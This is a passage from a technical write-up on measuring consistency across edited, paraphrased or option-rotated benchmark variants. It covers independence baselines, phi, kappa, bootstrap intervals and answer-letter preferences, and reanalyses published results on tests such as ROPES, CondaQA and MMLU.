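| Test | Pairs | Accuracy, original / edited | Group score | Relative consistency | Excess in points | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 150 | 64.7% / 46.0% | 17.3% | about 0% | −12.5 (−15.8 to −9.1) | −0.52 |
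| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 90.3% / 85.7% | 78.8% | 97.6% | +1.4 (−0.4 to +3.2) | 0.14 |
| ROPES | 974 | 47.7% / 32.5% | 17.6% | 97.8% | +2.1 (+0.6 to +3.6) | 0.09 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 38.0% / 14.0% | 8.0% | 95.2% | +2.7 (+1.3 to +4.1) | 0.16 |

The parsing and ROPES models have nearly the same group score, so the group scores alone don't show how differently the two models compare with chance. The parser's pooled accuracy is 55.3%, and almost every random arrangement of its right answers would complete more pairs than it did. The ROPES model's pooled accuracy is 40.1%, and it completed at least as many pairs as 97.8% of random arrangements of its right answers would.

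The ranks are less reliable for comparing the three tests with a positive excess. MC-TACO has the lowest rank of the three, although it has the highest phi and excess. This is because the count uses the pooled accuracy of 26.0%, which overstates the baseline here. The pooled accuracy gives an expected group score of about 6.8%, compared with 5.3% from the separate accuracies.

An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of right answers on each variant type. If the model got r₁ originals and r₂ edited versions right, the share of arrangements that complete exactly c pairs is:

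C(r₁, c) × C(n − r₁, r₂ − c) / C(n, r₂)

Fisher's exact test, a standard test of whether two yes/no outcomes are related, uses this formula. The formula raises MC-TACO's rank from 95.2% to above 99.9%.

PERSPECTRUM's rank of 97.6% rests on a difference of about three pairs, since the model completed 171 of the 217 pairs and the baseline predicts about 168. The excess also depends on Johnson and Marasović's stated assumption that the published accuracy on original questions, which comes from the full test set, holds for the sample of originals that Gardner and colleagues edited. If the model got 92% of the sampled originals right instead of 90.3%, the excess would disappear, and chance differences of that size are common in samples of 217. The parser's negative excess is much less sensitive to this assumption, because its accuracy on the sampled originals would have to be 38% instead of 64.7%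 to remove it.

### Saturation

Relative consistency also depends on the size of the test, even when accuracy and group score stay the same. A model with 65% accuracy and a 45% group score has a relative consistency of 87.8% on 20 pairs, 93.0% on 100 pairs and above 99.9% on 1,000 pairs. With 75% accuracy and a 55% group score, relative consistency falls from 37.1% on 100 pairs to about 2% on 1,000.

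In this respect the rank acts like a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null model is true. A rank close to 100% corresponds to a very small p-value for a positive excess. In large tests, the rank depends almost entirely on phi times the square root of the number of pairs, so a weak correlation across many pairs can produce the same rank as a strong correlation across a few.

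In a second reanalysis, Johnson and Marasović examined results from *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Dasigi and colleagues, 2021), which compared ways of training a model on groups of closely related questions. Standard training raises the probability of the right answer to each question separately. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of answers that belong to other questions in the group. Contrastive estimation raises the score of the correct combination of question and answer relative to other combinations in the group. Dua and colleagues added each of the last two methods to standard training.

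On 844 pairs of ROPES questions, standard training gave 65.7% accuracy and a group score of 52.1%. Adding unlikelihood training gave 68.3% and 55.6%, and adding contrastive estimation gave 76.6% and 64.7%. All three models had a relative consistency of 100.0%. Johnson and Marasović took this as evidence that the new methods improved accuracy and group score without lowering relative consistency, and described this as the right way to improve.

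But with 844 pairs, any phi above about 0.11 gives a rank that rounds to 100.0%. Phi is about 0.40 for standard training, 0.41 for unlikelihood training and 0.34 for contrastive estimation, so each value could fall by more than half without changing the rounded rank.

A high rank can also come from uneven difficulty, which the count does not account for. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering each variant correctly on half the items and a 45% chance on the rest, with no other link between variants. Its expected accuracy is 65% and its expected group score is 46.25%, four points above the baseline. On 844 pairs, its rank would normally be 100.0%. Such a rank is strong evidence against a null model in which every question is equally hard, but few evaluators would have believed it.

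### Measures of size

Several other statistics measure how large a deviation is, and they can rank models differently by consistency. The next table shows them for the three models of Dua and colleagues. The second column gives the value each statistic would take if errors were independent and accuracy were p on both questions of a pair.

| Measure | Independent errors | Standard | + Unlikelihood | + Contrastive |
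|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative consistency | about 50% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Excess, in points | 0 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Position between the bounds | 1 − p | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Group score ÷ accuracy | p | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fully right ÷ at least partly right | p / (2 − p) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 1 − (accuracy − group score) | 1 − p(1 − p) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

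The model with contrastive estimation ranks last on excess, phi and position between the bounds, and first on the bottom three measures. The measures disagree because, as the second column shows, only excess and phi have a fixed value when errors are independent. The other measures still change with accuracy in that case.

The ratio of group score to accuracy is the easiest to interpret, since it is the chance that a model that got one question of a pair right also got the other right. Under independence, this ratio equals the accuracy, p, so it would have risen from 0.66 under standard training to 0.77 under contrastive estimation. The observed ratio rose only from 0.79 to 0.84. Phi corrects for the ratio's dependence on accuracy. When both questions have the same accuracy, phi is the ratio minus p, divided by the largest value that difference can take, 1 − p.

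The position between the bounds is 0 at the lowest group score that accuracy allows and 1 at the highest. For accuracies of 50% or more, independent errors give a position of 1 − p, which is 0.34 for standard training and 0.23 for contrastive estimation. So a model can have a lower position just because it is more accurate. Johnson and Marasović considered this measure and the share of at least partly right pairs that are fully right, but preferred relative consistency because the simpler measures lack a probabilistic interpretation. That is a good reason to use a rank when testing for chance, but a rank does not measure how large the deviation is.

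The excess gives the number of additional groups the model completed, which is what a user would notice. But phi is better for comparing models with different accuracies, because the largest possible excess shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The excess is also hard to compare between groups of different sizes. With 26 variants per item and 90% accuracy on each, the baseline is only 6.5%, so nearly all of any high group score counts as excess.

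**Cohen's kappa.** A statistic closely related to phi comes from research on agreement between two judges. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), applied Cohen's kappa to right-or-wrong outcomes in order to compare image classifiers with people, and called the result *error consistency*. Raw agreement is a poor measure because it mostly reflects accuracy. As Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, point out, two observers with 95% accuracy and independent errors are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of questions. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

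kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa's two observers can also be one model on two variants. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) used kappa this way for videos filmed from a person's own point of view. Some clips had separate questions about the person's goal, beliefs and next actions. Within a model, correctness generally agreed more between the belief and action questions than between other combinations. This fits how Li and colleagues had generated the belief and action options, which was in matched pairs.

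Athreya and Malladi show that the top of the kappa formula equals twice the covariance, which for pairs is twice the excess. Kappa and phi therefore scale the same quantity differently:

kappa = 2 × covariance / ( p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) )

Phi and kappa are identical when the two accuracies are equal. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero. With accuracies of 90% and 50%, for example, phi can reach 0.33 but kappa only 0.20. *Beyond accuracy* prefers kappa on the grounds that correlation is not a suitable measure of agreement, but the choice hardly matters for variants with similar accuracies.

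*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a probability of copying. Suppose that a model's result on the second variant copies its result on the first with a certain probability, and is otherwise an independent draw with the same accuracy. Kappa then equals the probability of copying. For standard training on ROPES, a kappa of 0.40 means copying on 40% of pairs and independence on the other 60%. This gives a group score of 0.4 × 65.7% + 0.6 × 43.2%, or about 52%, as observed. Other processes, such as uneven difficulty, could produce the same kappa.

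When accuracies differ, kappa also depends on how far apart they are. Klein and colleagues show that kappa is zero whenever the model is perfect on exactly one of the two variant types. They recommend reading kappa alongside the accuracies.

**Easy and hard questions.** Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, designed a measure for pairs in which one question is a harder version of the other. For example, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses, and the hard one adds two windows per bedroom and asks for the number of windows. Their consistency score is the chance that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right. They then place this score on a scale between two reference values:

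relative score = (consistency score − lower value) / (upper value − lower value)

The lower value is the model's overall accuracy on easy questions, which is the value expected under independence. The upper value is expected if the model's chance of answering the easy question correctly exceeds its chance on the matching hard question by the same amount in every pair.

On programming questions, GPT-4 Turbo got 85.5% of the easy questions right overall and 88.1% when it had solved the hard version. Its upper value was 93.0%, so its relative score was 34.8%. Llama2-70B-Chat got 34.5% right overall and 74.7% when it had solved the hard version, with an upper value of 83.8% and a relative score of 81.5%. GPT-4 Turbo is much more accurate and has the higher consistency score, but for Llama2-70B-Chat, success on a hard question is far more informative about success on the easy one. Llama2-70B-Chat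 also has the larger excess in group score, at about 8 points compared with about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The scale becomes unstable when a model is very accurate. Claude-3 Opus had reference values of 96.5% and 98.1% on mathematics questions, so a 0.1-point change in its consistency score would move its relative score by about six points. Neither reference value is a strict limit, and a model with a negative excess would score below zero. Yang and colleagues derived strict limits but found them too far apart to be useful.

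A more basic problem is that the relative score measures only how closely difficulty on the two versions matches, and cannot detect any other link between them. Yang and colleagues estimated each model's chance of success on every question from repeated attempts, and assumed that attempts at the two questions in a pair are independent. Under that assumption, the consistency score can exceed the easy accuracy only if pairs differ in difficulty and the same pairs tend to be harder in both versions.

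*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) proposed the **Consistency Index**, the measure in the last row of the table. To calculate it, subtract the group score from accuracy on the original questions, then subtract the difference from 1. The difference cannot be larger than the accuracy, so a model that gets 10% of the original questions right always scores at least 0.90, and a model that gets none right scores a perfect 1.

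Their results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, show the effect. Each question had 26 variants with altered answer options. BioMistral got 38% of the original questions right and passed 11% of the groups, for an index of 0.73. BioMedical Llama3 got 73% right and passed 31%, for an index of 0.58. But the ratio of group score to accuracy ranks the models in the opposite order, at 0.29 for BioMistral and 0.42 for BioMedical Llama3. Cavalin and colleagues use the index to scale down accuracy, so a model that is never right gets a final score of zero. But the scaling still reduces the scores of inaccurate models by a smaller proportion. It takes about a quarter off BioMistral's accuracy and more than two fifths off BioMedical Llama3's.

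### Error bars from whole groups

Evaluators usually put an error bar on these statistics with the *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the test with a new sample of items. From a test with 200 groups, they draw 200 groups at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the statistic. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

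Each draw must take whole groups. If an evaluator resampled the original and edited questions separately, an original would usually be paired with an edited version of a different question, and the excess would average about zero whatever the model did. Klein and colleagues therefore keep the two outcomes for each question together when they resample kappa. Athreya and Malladi also recalculate the expected agreement in every draw. The independence baseline should be recalculated in the same way, because the accuracies used to compute it are uncertain.

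Resampling whole groups also changes the standard error of accuracy. For the standard model on ROPES, treating the 1,688 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points. Resampling pairs gives about 1.4 points, because the two answers in a pair are correlated and so carry less information than two unrelated ones.

The percentages of pairs with two, one and no right answers are enough to calculate an interval for a model's phi. For standard training on ROPES, these are 52.1%, 27.2% and 20.7%, and a large-sample approximation to the bootstrap gives an interval of 0.33 to 0.46. For contrastive estimation, the interval is 0.26 to 0.41. The fall in phi from 0.40 to 0.34 could therefore be chance. A more precise comparison is possible when both models have answered the same questions. As Athreya and Malladi note, the evaluator can then resample the same items for both models and calculate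 the difference between them each time. This requires each model's results on every item, which summary tables do not contain.

Resampling variants instead of items measures how much the score depends on the choice of rewrites. Cavalin and colleagues drew 100 variants at random from their 26, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that GPT-4o's final score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the score depends little on which rewrites they used. The uncertainty from having only 1,273 medical questions is about ten times as large, at roughly 0.011.

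An evaluator can test whether chance explains the deviation by shuffling the results. Each shuffle randomly reassigns the right and wrong outcomes among the items, separately for each variant type. This preserves every accuracy but breaks any link between variants. The p-value for a positive excess is the share of shuffles that match or exceed the observed group score. For pairs, this approximates Fisher's exact test, and it works equally well for groups of three or more. Like relative consistency, it cannot distinguish a link between variants from uneven difficulty.

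Estimates of kappa from small tests have wide intervals. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. When accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, small samples also make the bootstrap values of kappa too low, because some draws contain no errors, or no successes, for one classifier and give a kappa of zero. Klein and colleagues added intervals to published comparisons between vision models and people. The general gap between models and people remained, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

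## What does a group score below the baseline reveal?

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of yes/no questions, each made up of an original and an edited version with opposite correct answers. The model answers both versions correctly in 40 pairs. In the other 60, it gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one right and one wrong and fails the pair. If it gets the original right in 30 of these pairs and the edited version right in the other 30, its accuracy is 70% on each version. The independence baseline is then 49% (0.7 × 0.7), but the group score is 40%.

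The same behaviour has the opposite effect when the variants are paraphrases instead of label-changing edits. The unchanging answer is then right on both variants for 30 of the 60 items and wrong on both for the other 30. Accuracy is still 70%, and the group score is now 70% too.

| Pairs | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy | Baseline | Group score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
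| Label-changing | 40 | 60 | 0 | 70% | 49% | 40% | −9 |
| Label-preserving | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 49% | 70% | +21 |

These are the lowest and highest group scores possible with 70% accuracy on each variant type. The parser in the previous section scored 12.5 points below its baseline, possibly because it attaches every "with" phrase to the verb. It would then get "spaghetti with forks" right and "spaghetti with meatballs" wrong.

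The nine-point deficit understates how much ignoring the edit lowers the group score. A model that answered the same 40 items correctly and chose every other answer by a separate coin flip would also have 70% accuracy, but it would complete 55% of its pairs. Ignoring the edit therefore lowers the score by 15 points in this example. The baseline is lower than 55% because it treats all items as equally hard.

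In many datasets only some of the edits change the answer. Let s be the share that do, and p the model's accuracy. The unchanging answer is right half the time, so the model must be using it on a share 2(1 − p) of the items. It fails all of these items where the edit changes the answer, and half of them where it does not. Its group score is therefore 1 − (1 − p)(1 + s), and subtracting the baseline p² gives:

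excess = (1 − p)(p − s)

The group score equals the baseline when the share of answer-changing edits equals the accuracy. If both are 70%, a model could ignore the edit on 60% of items and still score at the baseline. An evaluator who has the individual results should therefore separate answer-changing pairs from answer-preserving ones before calculating anything.

### Which accuracies go into the baseline

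A model that always answers yes has 50% accuracy on balanced pairs, so its pooled baseline is 25%, but its group score is zero. *MME*, an image test by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), uses such pairs, with one question per image whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. Always answering yes therefore scores the same as guessing on single questions but far below guessing on pairs.

The deficit disappears if the evaluator calculates accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. The model gets 100% of the yes questions right and 0% of the no questions. The baseline is the product of these accuracies, which is zero and equals the group score. The model's bias toward yes therefore explains the whole deficit.

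Splitting the accuracies does not always remove the deficit. The next table shows the earlier model that knows 40 of 100 items, with different shares of yes among its unchanging answers on the other 60.

| Unchanging answer on the 60 items | Accuracy when yes / no is correct | Pooled baseline | Split baseline | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on all 60 | 100% / 40% | 49% | 40% | 40% |
| Yes on 48, no on 12 | 88% / 52% | 49% | 45.8% | 40% |
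| Yes on 30, no on 30 | 70% / 70% | 49% | 49% | 40% |

In the first row, the model has one default answer for the whole test, and the split baseline accounts for the whole deficit. In the last row, the default varies from item to item and cancels out overall, so the split changes nothing. In the middle row, the deficit is 9 points against the pooled baseline and 5.8 against the split baseline. The remaining 3.2 points are due to the overall preference for yes. They equal the square of half the gap between the two accuracies, the same correction that applied to pooled accuracy earlier.

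Comparing the two baselines therefore distinguishes a global answer preference from insensitivity that varies by item. Recalibrating the model's overall tendency to answer yes could help with a global preference, but not with a default answer that depends on the question.

Splitting the items into originals and edited versions does not account for a bias toward one answer, as splitting by correct answer does. If half of the originals have the answer yes, a model that always answers yes gets 50% of the originals and 50% of the edited versions right, so the baseline is 25%, the same as the pooled baseline. The original/edited split can also hide a deficit. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to all the originals and repeats them on the edited versions of the 60 items it doesn't understand. Its accuracies are 100% and 40%, and their product equals its group score of 40%. If the items are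 instead split by correct answer, with yes and no balanced among the originals, both accuracies are 70%, and the group score is nine points below the baseline of 49%.

For questions with more than two possible answers, the evaluator can sort the pairs by their combination of correct answers, calculate a baseline within each combination, and average the results. This requires accuracy broken down by correct answer, which papers seldom publish.

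The two accuracies may differ because the model prefers one answer or because questions with that answer are easier. For example, a single matching sentence in a passage may be enough to answer yes, while answering no requires checking the whole passage. Both explanations give the same split baseline.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed language models the original and the officially corrected version of a passage of EU law and asked which one applies, A or B. The models saw each pair in both orders, so the correct version was A once and B once. The four larger models, with 24 to 235 billion parameters, had a strong global preference for B, which they answered in 82% to 95% of cases. They chose the same version in both orders in only 44 of 236 pairs.

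In the other 192 pairs, the models picked the right version in one order and the wrong one in the other. This puts the group score about 16 points below the pooled baseline, whichever version they chose in the remaining 44 pairs. If the baseline uses separate accuracies for the corrected version at A and at B, the deficit is at most about 6 points, so most of the 16-point deficit comes from the general preference for B.

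The same four models did use the content when each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction. They chose the same version in 235 of 236 pairs and were right 99% to 100% of the time. Without the labels, they apparently could not tell which version applied and chose by position instead. The deficit reveals this reliance on position, but not its cause.

### Negation questions

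CondaQA (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022), the reading test about negation, has both label-preserving and label-changing edits of the same passages. Crowdworkers edited each Wikipedia passage, which contained a negation, in three ways. The paraphrase edit rewords the negated statement, and the scope edit changes what the negation applies to. For example, one passage states that Sunni scholars trust certain narrators whom Shia scholars reject, and the scope edit swaps the two groups. The affirmative edit removes the negation. Crowdworkers then answered the same questions about the original passage and its three edits, and almost all the answers are yes, no or don't know.

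Scope edits change the correct answer for 70.6% of questions and affirmative edits for 77.7%, so some pairs of each type still share an answer. Even so, if a model tends to repeat its answers, paraphrases should produce a much higher excess than the other two edits.

The table gives the group score for each original paired with one edited version, with the baseline in brackets. The first row, from Ravichander and colleagues, is a rule that answers "No" to everything. The figures for BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, come from *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025). The last two rows use results from Johnson and Marasović for two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model from 2022.

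| Model | Accuracy | Paraphrase pairs | Scope pairs | Affirmative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 47.8% | 51.5% (22.8%) | 16.5% (22.8%) | 8.7% (22.8%) |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 48.4% (25.0%) | 17.0% (24.3%) | 11.1% (22.1%) |
| BERT-base | 45.4% | 40.5% (20.0%) | 15.2% (20.2%) | 14.1% (21.2%) |
| UnifiedQA-v2 large | 67.2% | 58.2% (44.0%) | 42.9% (44.7%) | 42.4% (45.0%) |
| UnifiedQA-v2 3B | 75.6% | 71.4% (58.2%) | 56.1% (55.1%) | 60.7% (59.0%) |

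The baseline for always answering "No" uses pooled accuracy because Ravichander and colleagues do not give separate figures for that rule. The other baselines use separate accuracies for originals and edited versions. For UnifiedQA-v2, Johnson and Marasović published only accuracies that combine two or four variant types, but these are enough to calculate the accuracy for each type.

BERT-base scores about 20 points above the independence baseline on paraphrases, but 5 points below it on scope edits and 7 below on affirmative edits. The test set has 1,402 complete groups, so chance would typically move these figures by less than one point. RoBERTa-base shows a larger reversal, from 23 points above the baseline on paraphrases to 11 below on affirmative edits.

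RoBERTa-base also scores close to the rule that always answers "No". Its accuracy is within half a point of the rule's, and its three group scores are within about three points. It may have learned little more than to give the most common answer, in which case its deficit reflects a preference for that answer across all questions. BERT-base's results are further from the rule's, especially on paraphrases, so its default answer may vary more between questions. Separate accuracies for each correct answer would settle this, but neither paper reports them for these models.

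The evidence for UnifiedQA-v2 is weaker. The large version scores 14 points above the baseline on paraphrases, 1.8 points below it on scope edits, and 2.7 points below it on affirmative edits. The published percentages imply 196 groups, so the two deficits are only about four and five pairs. Relative consistency is 17% on scope edits and 10% on affirmative edits, and neither is low enough to rule out chance.

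The 3B version scores above the baseline on all three edits, by 13 points on paraphrases and by one to two points on scope and affirmative edits. The one-to-two-point excesses may be only weak evidence that it responds to those edits properly. By the earlier formula, a model with the same accuracy that knew some items and never changed its answer on the rest would score about 0.9 points above the baseline on scope edits and 0.2 points below it on affirmative edits, because about a quarter of the edits leave the correct answer unchanged.

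Ravichander and colleagues looked at the two kinds of scope edit separately, using their own trained copy of the 3B model, which had an overall accuracy of 73.3%. When this model answered the original question correctly, it also got the edited version right in 91.0% of cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 63.2% of cases where it changed. Combined in their actual proportions, the two rates give about 71%, close to the overall accuracy, because the above-average and below-average results nearly cancel.

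Ravichander and colleagues also examined 1,080 pairs in which removing the negation changes the correct answer. The 3B model changed its answer in 43.5% of them. In the other 56.5%, it gave the same answer to both questions, so it got at most one right. The researchers took the 43.5% as a sign that the model was somewhat sensitive to negation, in contrast to earlier findings about older models. The result is consistent with a model that responds to the negation in some passages and overlooks it in others.

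Rezaei and Blanco's experiment also tests this interpretation of a deficit, because it tried to make models more sensitive to negation. They took pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and made altered copies by adding a negation to the second sentence or removing one. They trained models to judge whether the second sentence really followed the first, then gave them the usual training on CondaQA.

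This extra step raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 48.2% to 57.3%. Its excess rose from −7.3 to −0.2 points on scope edits and from −11.0 to +0.2 on affirmative edits, but fell from 23.4 to 16.9 on paraphrases. All three changes are in the direction we would expect if the model repeated one answer less often. The group score on affirmative edits rose from 11.1% to 34.6%, while the paraphrase score rose by only two points.

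The result was different for BERT-base with a combined version that also trained the model to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 47.8%, which Rezaei and Blanco report as statistically significant, but the affirmative score fell from 14.1% to 12.1% and the deficit grew from 7.1 to 9.7 points. Always answering "No", the most common answer, would also give 47.8% accuracy. The model may therefore have improved partly by answering "No" more often, although the published scores aren't enough to confirm that.

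### Letter preferences under rotation

Rotating the options changes the letter of the correct answer, so a model that always picks the same letter again gets at most one variant right. With four options, however, it can also get both variants in a pair wrong, which changes the sign of the excess.

A model with an extreme letter preference can still score well above the baseline. For example, suppose a model knows 40% of the questions and answers A to the rest under every rotation. If the correct letters are evenly spread, its accuracy in each rotation is 55%, because it gets the 40% it knows plus a quarter of the remaining 60%. The baseline is then 30.3% for two rotations and 9.2% for all four. The group score is 40% in both cases, since the model gets only the known questions right every time. The split between known and unknown questions raises the group score by more than the letter preference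 lowers it. An evaluator looking for a letter preference must therefore examine which letters the model chooses.

Ali did this for the 24 models and 500 questions of the rotation study. The questions come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Llama-3.2-1B, the least accurate of the 24, chose A in 81% of its replies to the original questions. Ali also fitted a statistical model that treats each Llama-3.2-1B reply as either a known answer or a guess, and estimated that 90% of the guesses were A. Llama-3.2-1B was accurate when the correct option was at A, but did worse than random guessing when it was at any other letter. Two other small models chose D most often, Qwen2.5-0.5B in 58% of replies and SmolLM2-1.7B in 56%. None of the other 21 models chose any letter more than 35% of the time.

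The correct answers in the 500 questions are almost evenly divided among the four letters, so a preference for A has little effect on expected accuracy, but it does affect correlations. It makes a model's results differ across rotations of the same question and agree across different questions, because every question whose answer is at A becomes easier and every other question becomes harder.

Ali looked for this second effect by calculating phi for every pair of questions across the 24 models. An eigenvalue analysis then separated these correlations into distinct patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. The strongest pattern was general skill, since good models get most questions right and weak ones miss many. The second had an eigenvalue of 49.9, higher than Ali's simulations normally produced when models differed in only one skill.

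The second pattern followed the answer letter. If it had come from a gap in knowledge shared by some models, it would have followed the questions instead. Models that often chose D had low scores on the pattern (a correlation of −0.90), and models that often chose A had high ones (0.76). When Ali rotated the options, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.64 for letters and −0.06 to 0.16 for questions.

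Llama-3.2-1B, one of the 24 models, produced most of what looked like a second dimension of ability. Removing it lowered the eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, which is within the range of the one-skill simulations. Removing any other single model left the value between 47.1 and 52.4. A weaker letter pattern remained among the other 23 models.

Ali then required a correct answer in all four rotations. A guesser with a preference passes at most one question in 256 under this rule, so the rule removes the effect of a preference that affects only guesses. The second eigenvalue was then 29.0, close to the typical 28.2 in the one-skill simulations, and the pattern followed question difficulty.

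Even when scoring required correct answers on all four rotations, a joint test of the second, third and fourth patterns still found slightly more structure than one skill would produce, at about the 5% significance level. This extra structure disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of near-duplicates, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. It also disappeared when Llama-3.2-1B was excluded, whose letter preference may have still affected its all-four scores on questions it partly knew.

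**Global or question by question.** The comparison between pooled and split baselines has a close counterpart for rotated options. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, start from how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters, measured by the standard deviation of the letters' shares. They prove that, when every option appears equally often at each letter, this standard deviation is the product of two numbers:

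unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses different options under different rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares on those questions. The equation holds because a model that stays with one option picks each letter once, whether or not the option is correct, so only questions on which its choice changes can make the letter totals uneven.

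The model that knows 40% of questions and answers A to the rest has a flip rate of 60%. It answers A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% each, so its skew, the standard deviation of those shares, is 26 points. That is 60% of the 43-point skew among the questions it doesn't know, where every answer is A. If its default letter instead varied evenly from question to question, each letter would get 25% of the answers and the skew would be zero, but the flip rate and the share of failed groups would both still be 60%.

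Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and found that the skew and the flip rate respond to different remedies. One method estimates a model's overall letter preference and divides it out of the answer probabilities. This reduced the skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Another method combines the probabilities from each ordering and its reverse. It lowered the flip rate considerably, but partly by making models choose the same wrong option every time on more questions. The share of such questions rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

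Strong letter preferences may be less common in current models. Ok and colleagues found no detectable skew in GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra on MMLU questions. The flip rates were 3.6%, 34.2% and 11.6%, respectively, but much of this was variation between calls. GPT-6 Luna's answers differed 16.8% of the time when the same question was repeated with the options in the same order, compared with 21.0% when the order changed. For the other two models, reordering the options changed answers hardly more often than repeating the question did. This random variation weakens the correlation between variants but does not make the correlation negative.

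### Deficits without a shortcut

A faulty pair can produce the same result as a model that ignores the edit. An edit meant to switch the answer from yes to no may leave the meaning unchanged, or be so vague that a careful reader would still answer yes. A model that reads both versions properly then gives the same answer to both and gets one marked wrong.

The size of the effect depends on the model's performance on the sound pairs. If 20% of pairs are faulty and the model is perfect on the rest, its group score is 80%. With the marked errors divided evenly between originals and edited versions, its accuracy is 90% and the baseline is 81%, so the deficit is one point. If the model is instead 70% accurate on the sound pairs, with independent errors, the same faults produce a deficit of 4.4 points. If the model is perfect on the sound pairs and all the marked errors fall on the edited versions,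 there is no deficit, because its accuracy is 100% on the originals and 80% on the edited versions, and the product equals the group score.

To guard against faulty questions, Ravichander and colleagues had five people answer every question in the development and test sets. They generally kept a question only if at least four agreed, and discarded 1,160 questions from the test set. Even so, people got 93.7% of paraphrase pairs right, but only 86.5% of scope pairs and 88.2% of affirmative pairs. If the seven-point gap between paraphrase and scope pairs came entirely from faulty edits, a model with 70% accuracy on the sound pairs would have a deficit of about 1.5 points. The large UnifiedQA-v2 model's deficit on scope edits was 1.8 points, so faulty edits could account for most of it. They could not account for RoBERTa-base's 11-point deficit on affirmative edits, because more than 40% of the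 pairs would have to be faulty, and people could not have got 88% right if that were so.

Rotating the options can also create faulty variants, because an option such as "both A and B" changes meaning when the other options move. Ali found that 23 of the 500 questions had options that refer to other options, and removing those questions did not change the number of patterns beyond general skill.

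Edits can also make some items harder and others easier. Suppose that on half of the items a model has a 90% chance of answering the original correctly and a 50% chance on the edited version, and that these chances are reversed on the other half. Accuracy is 70% on both versions, so the baseline is 49%, but if the errors are otherwise independent, the group score is 45%. This deficit doesn't involve any answer preference, and it would disappear if the evaluator could label which version of each item was easier.

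Mismatched samples can also create a false deficit. If accuracy is measured on easier questions than the group score is, the baseline will be too high. In CondaQA, Ravichander and colleagues calculated accuracy on the whole test set, but group scores only for questions whose four versions all passed the checks. Those questions were probably clearer than the rest, so the baseline is more likely to be too low than too high, which would hide part of a deficit. The figures for BERT and RoBERTa may have a similar mismatch, but it is unlikely to explain deficits of 5 to 11 points alongside an excess of more than 20 points on paraphrases.

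An evaluator with access to the individual answers can check some of these explanations directly. On a yes/no test, if the model gets exactly one answer right in a pair whose labels differ, it gave the same answer to both questions. The evaluator can read a sample of these pairs to see how many of the edits really change the correct answer. On questions with more options, the model may have changed its answer and still got one wrong, which suggests an ordinary error on one variant rather than an ignored edit.

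## Why is a group score above the baseline not proof of consistency?

A group score can exceed the baseline without any link between variants. In an earlier example, a model had an 85% chance of success on half of the items and a 45% chance on the rest, and its expected group score was four points above the baseline.

Those four points come entirely from differences in difficulty between items. A right answer on one variant raises the chance of a right answer on the other from 65% to 71%, but only because it suggests that the item is one of the easier ones. If we already knew how easy each item was, the first answer would not help us predict the second.

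This happens with any spread of difficulty. Let θ be the chance of success on an item, the same for all k of its variants, and let m be the average of θ over the items. If the variants are independent once the item is fixed, the expected group score is the average of θᵏ, while the baseline is mᵏ. For k of 2 or more, the curve θᵏ bends upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at m:

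θᵏ ≥ mᵏ + k × mᵏ⁻¹ × (θ − m)

When we average both sides over the items, the last term disappears because the average of θ − m is zero. The average of θᵏ is therefore at least mᵏ, with equality only if every item has the same chance of success.

For pairs, the expected excess is the average of θ² minus m², which is the variance of θ. In the example, every chance is 0.2 away from the average of 0.65, so the variance is 0.04, or four points. Milletarì and Kundu derive the same identity for repeated runs, showing that the covariance between two runs of a randomly chosen task equals the variance between tasks, even though the runs are independent once the task is fixed.

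The excess therefore depends on the choice of test items as well as on the model. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, so that its expected excess is zero. An evaluator then adds 50 trivial tasks that the agent always passes and 50 impossible ones that it always fails. The agent's behavior hasn't changed and its accuracy is still 50%, but its expected group score for two runs rises from 25% to 37.5%.

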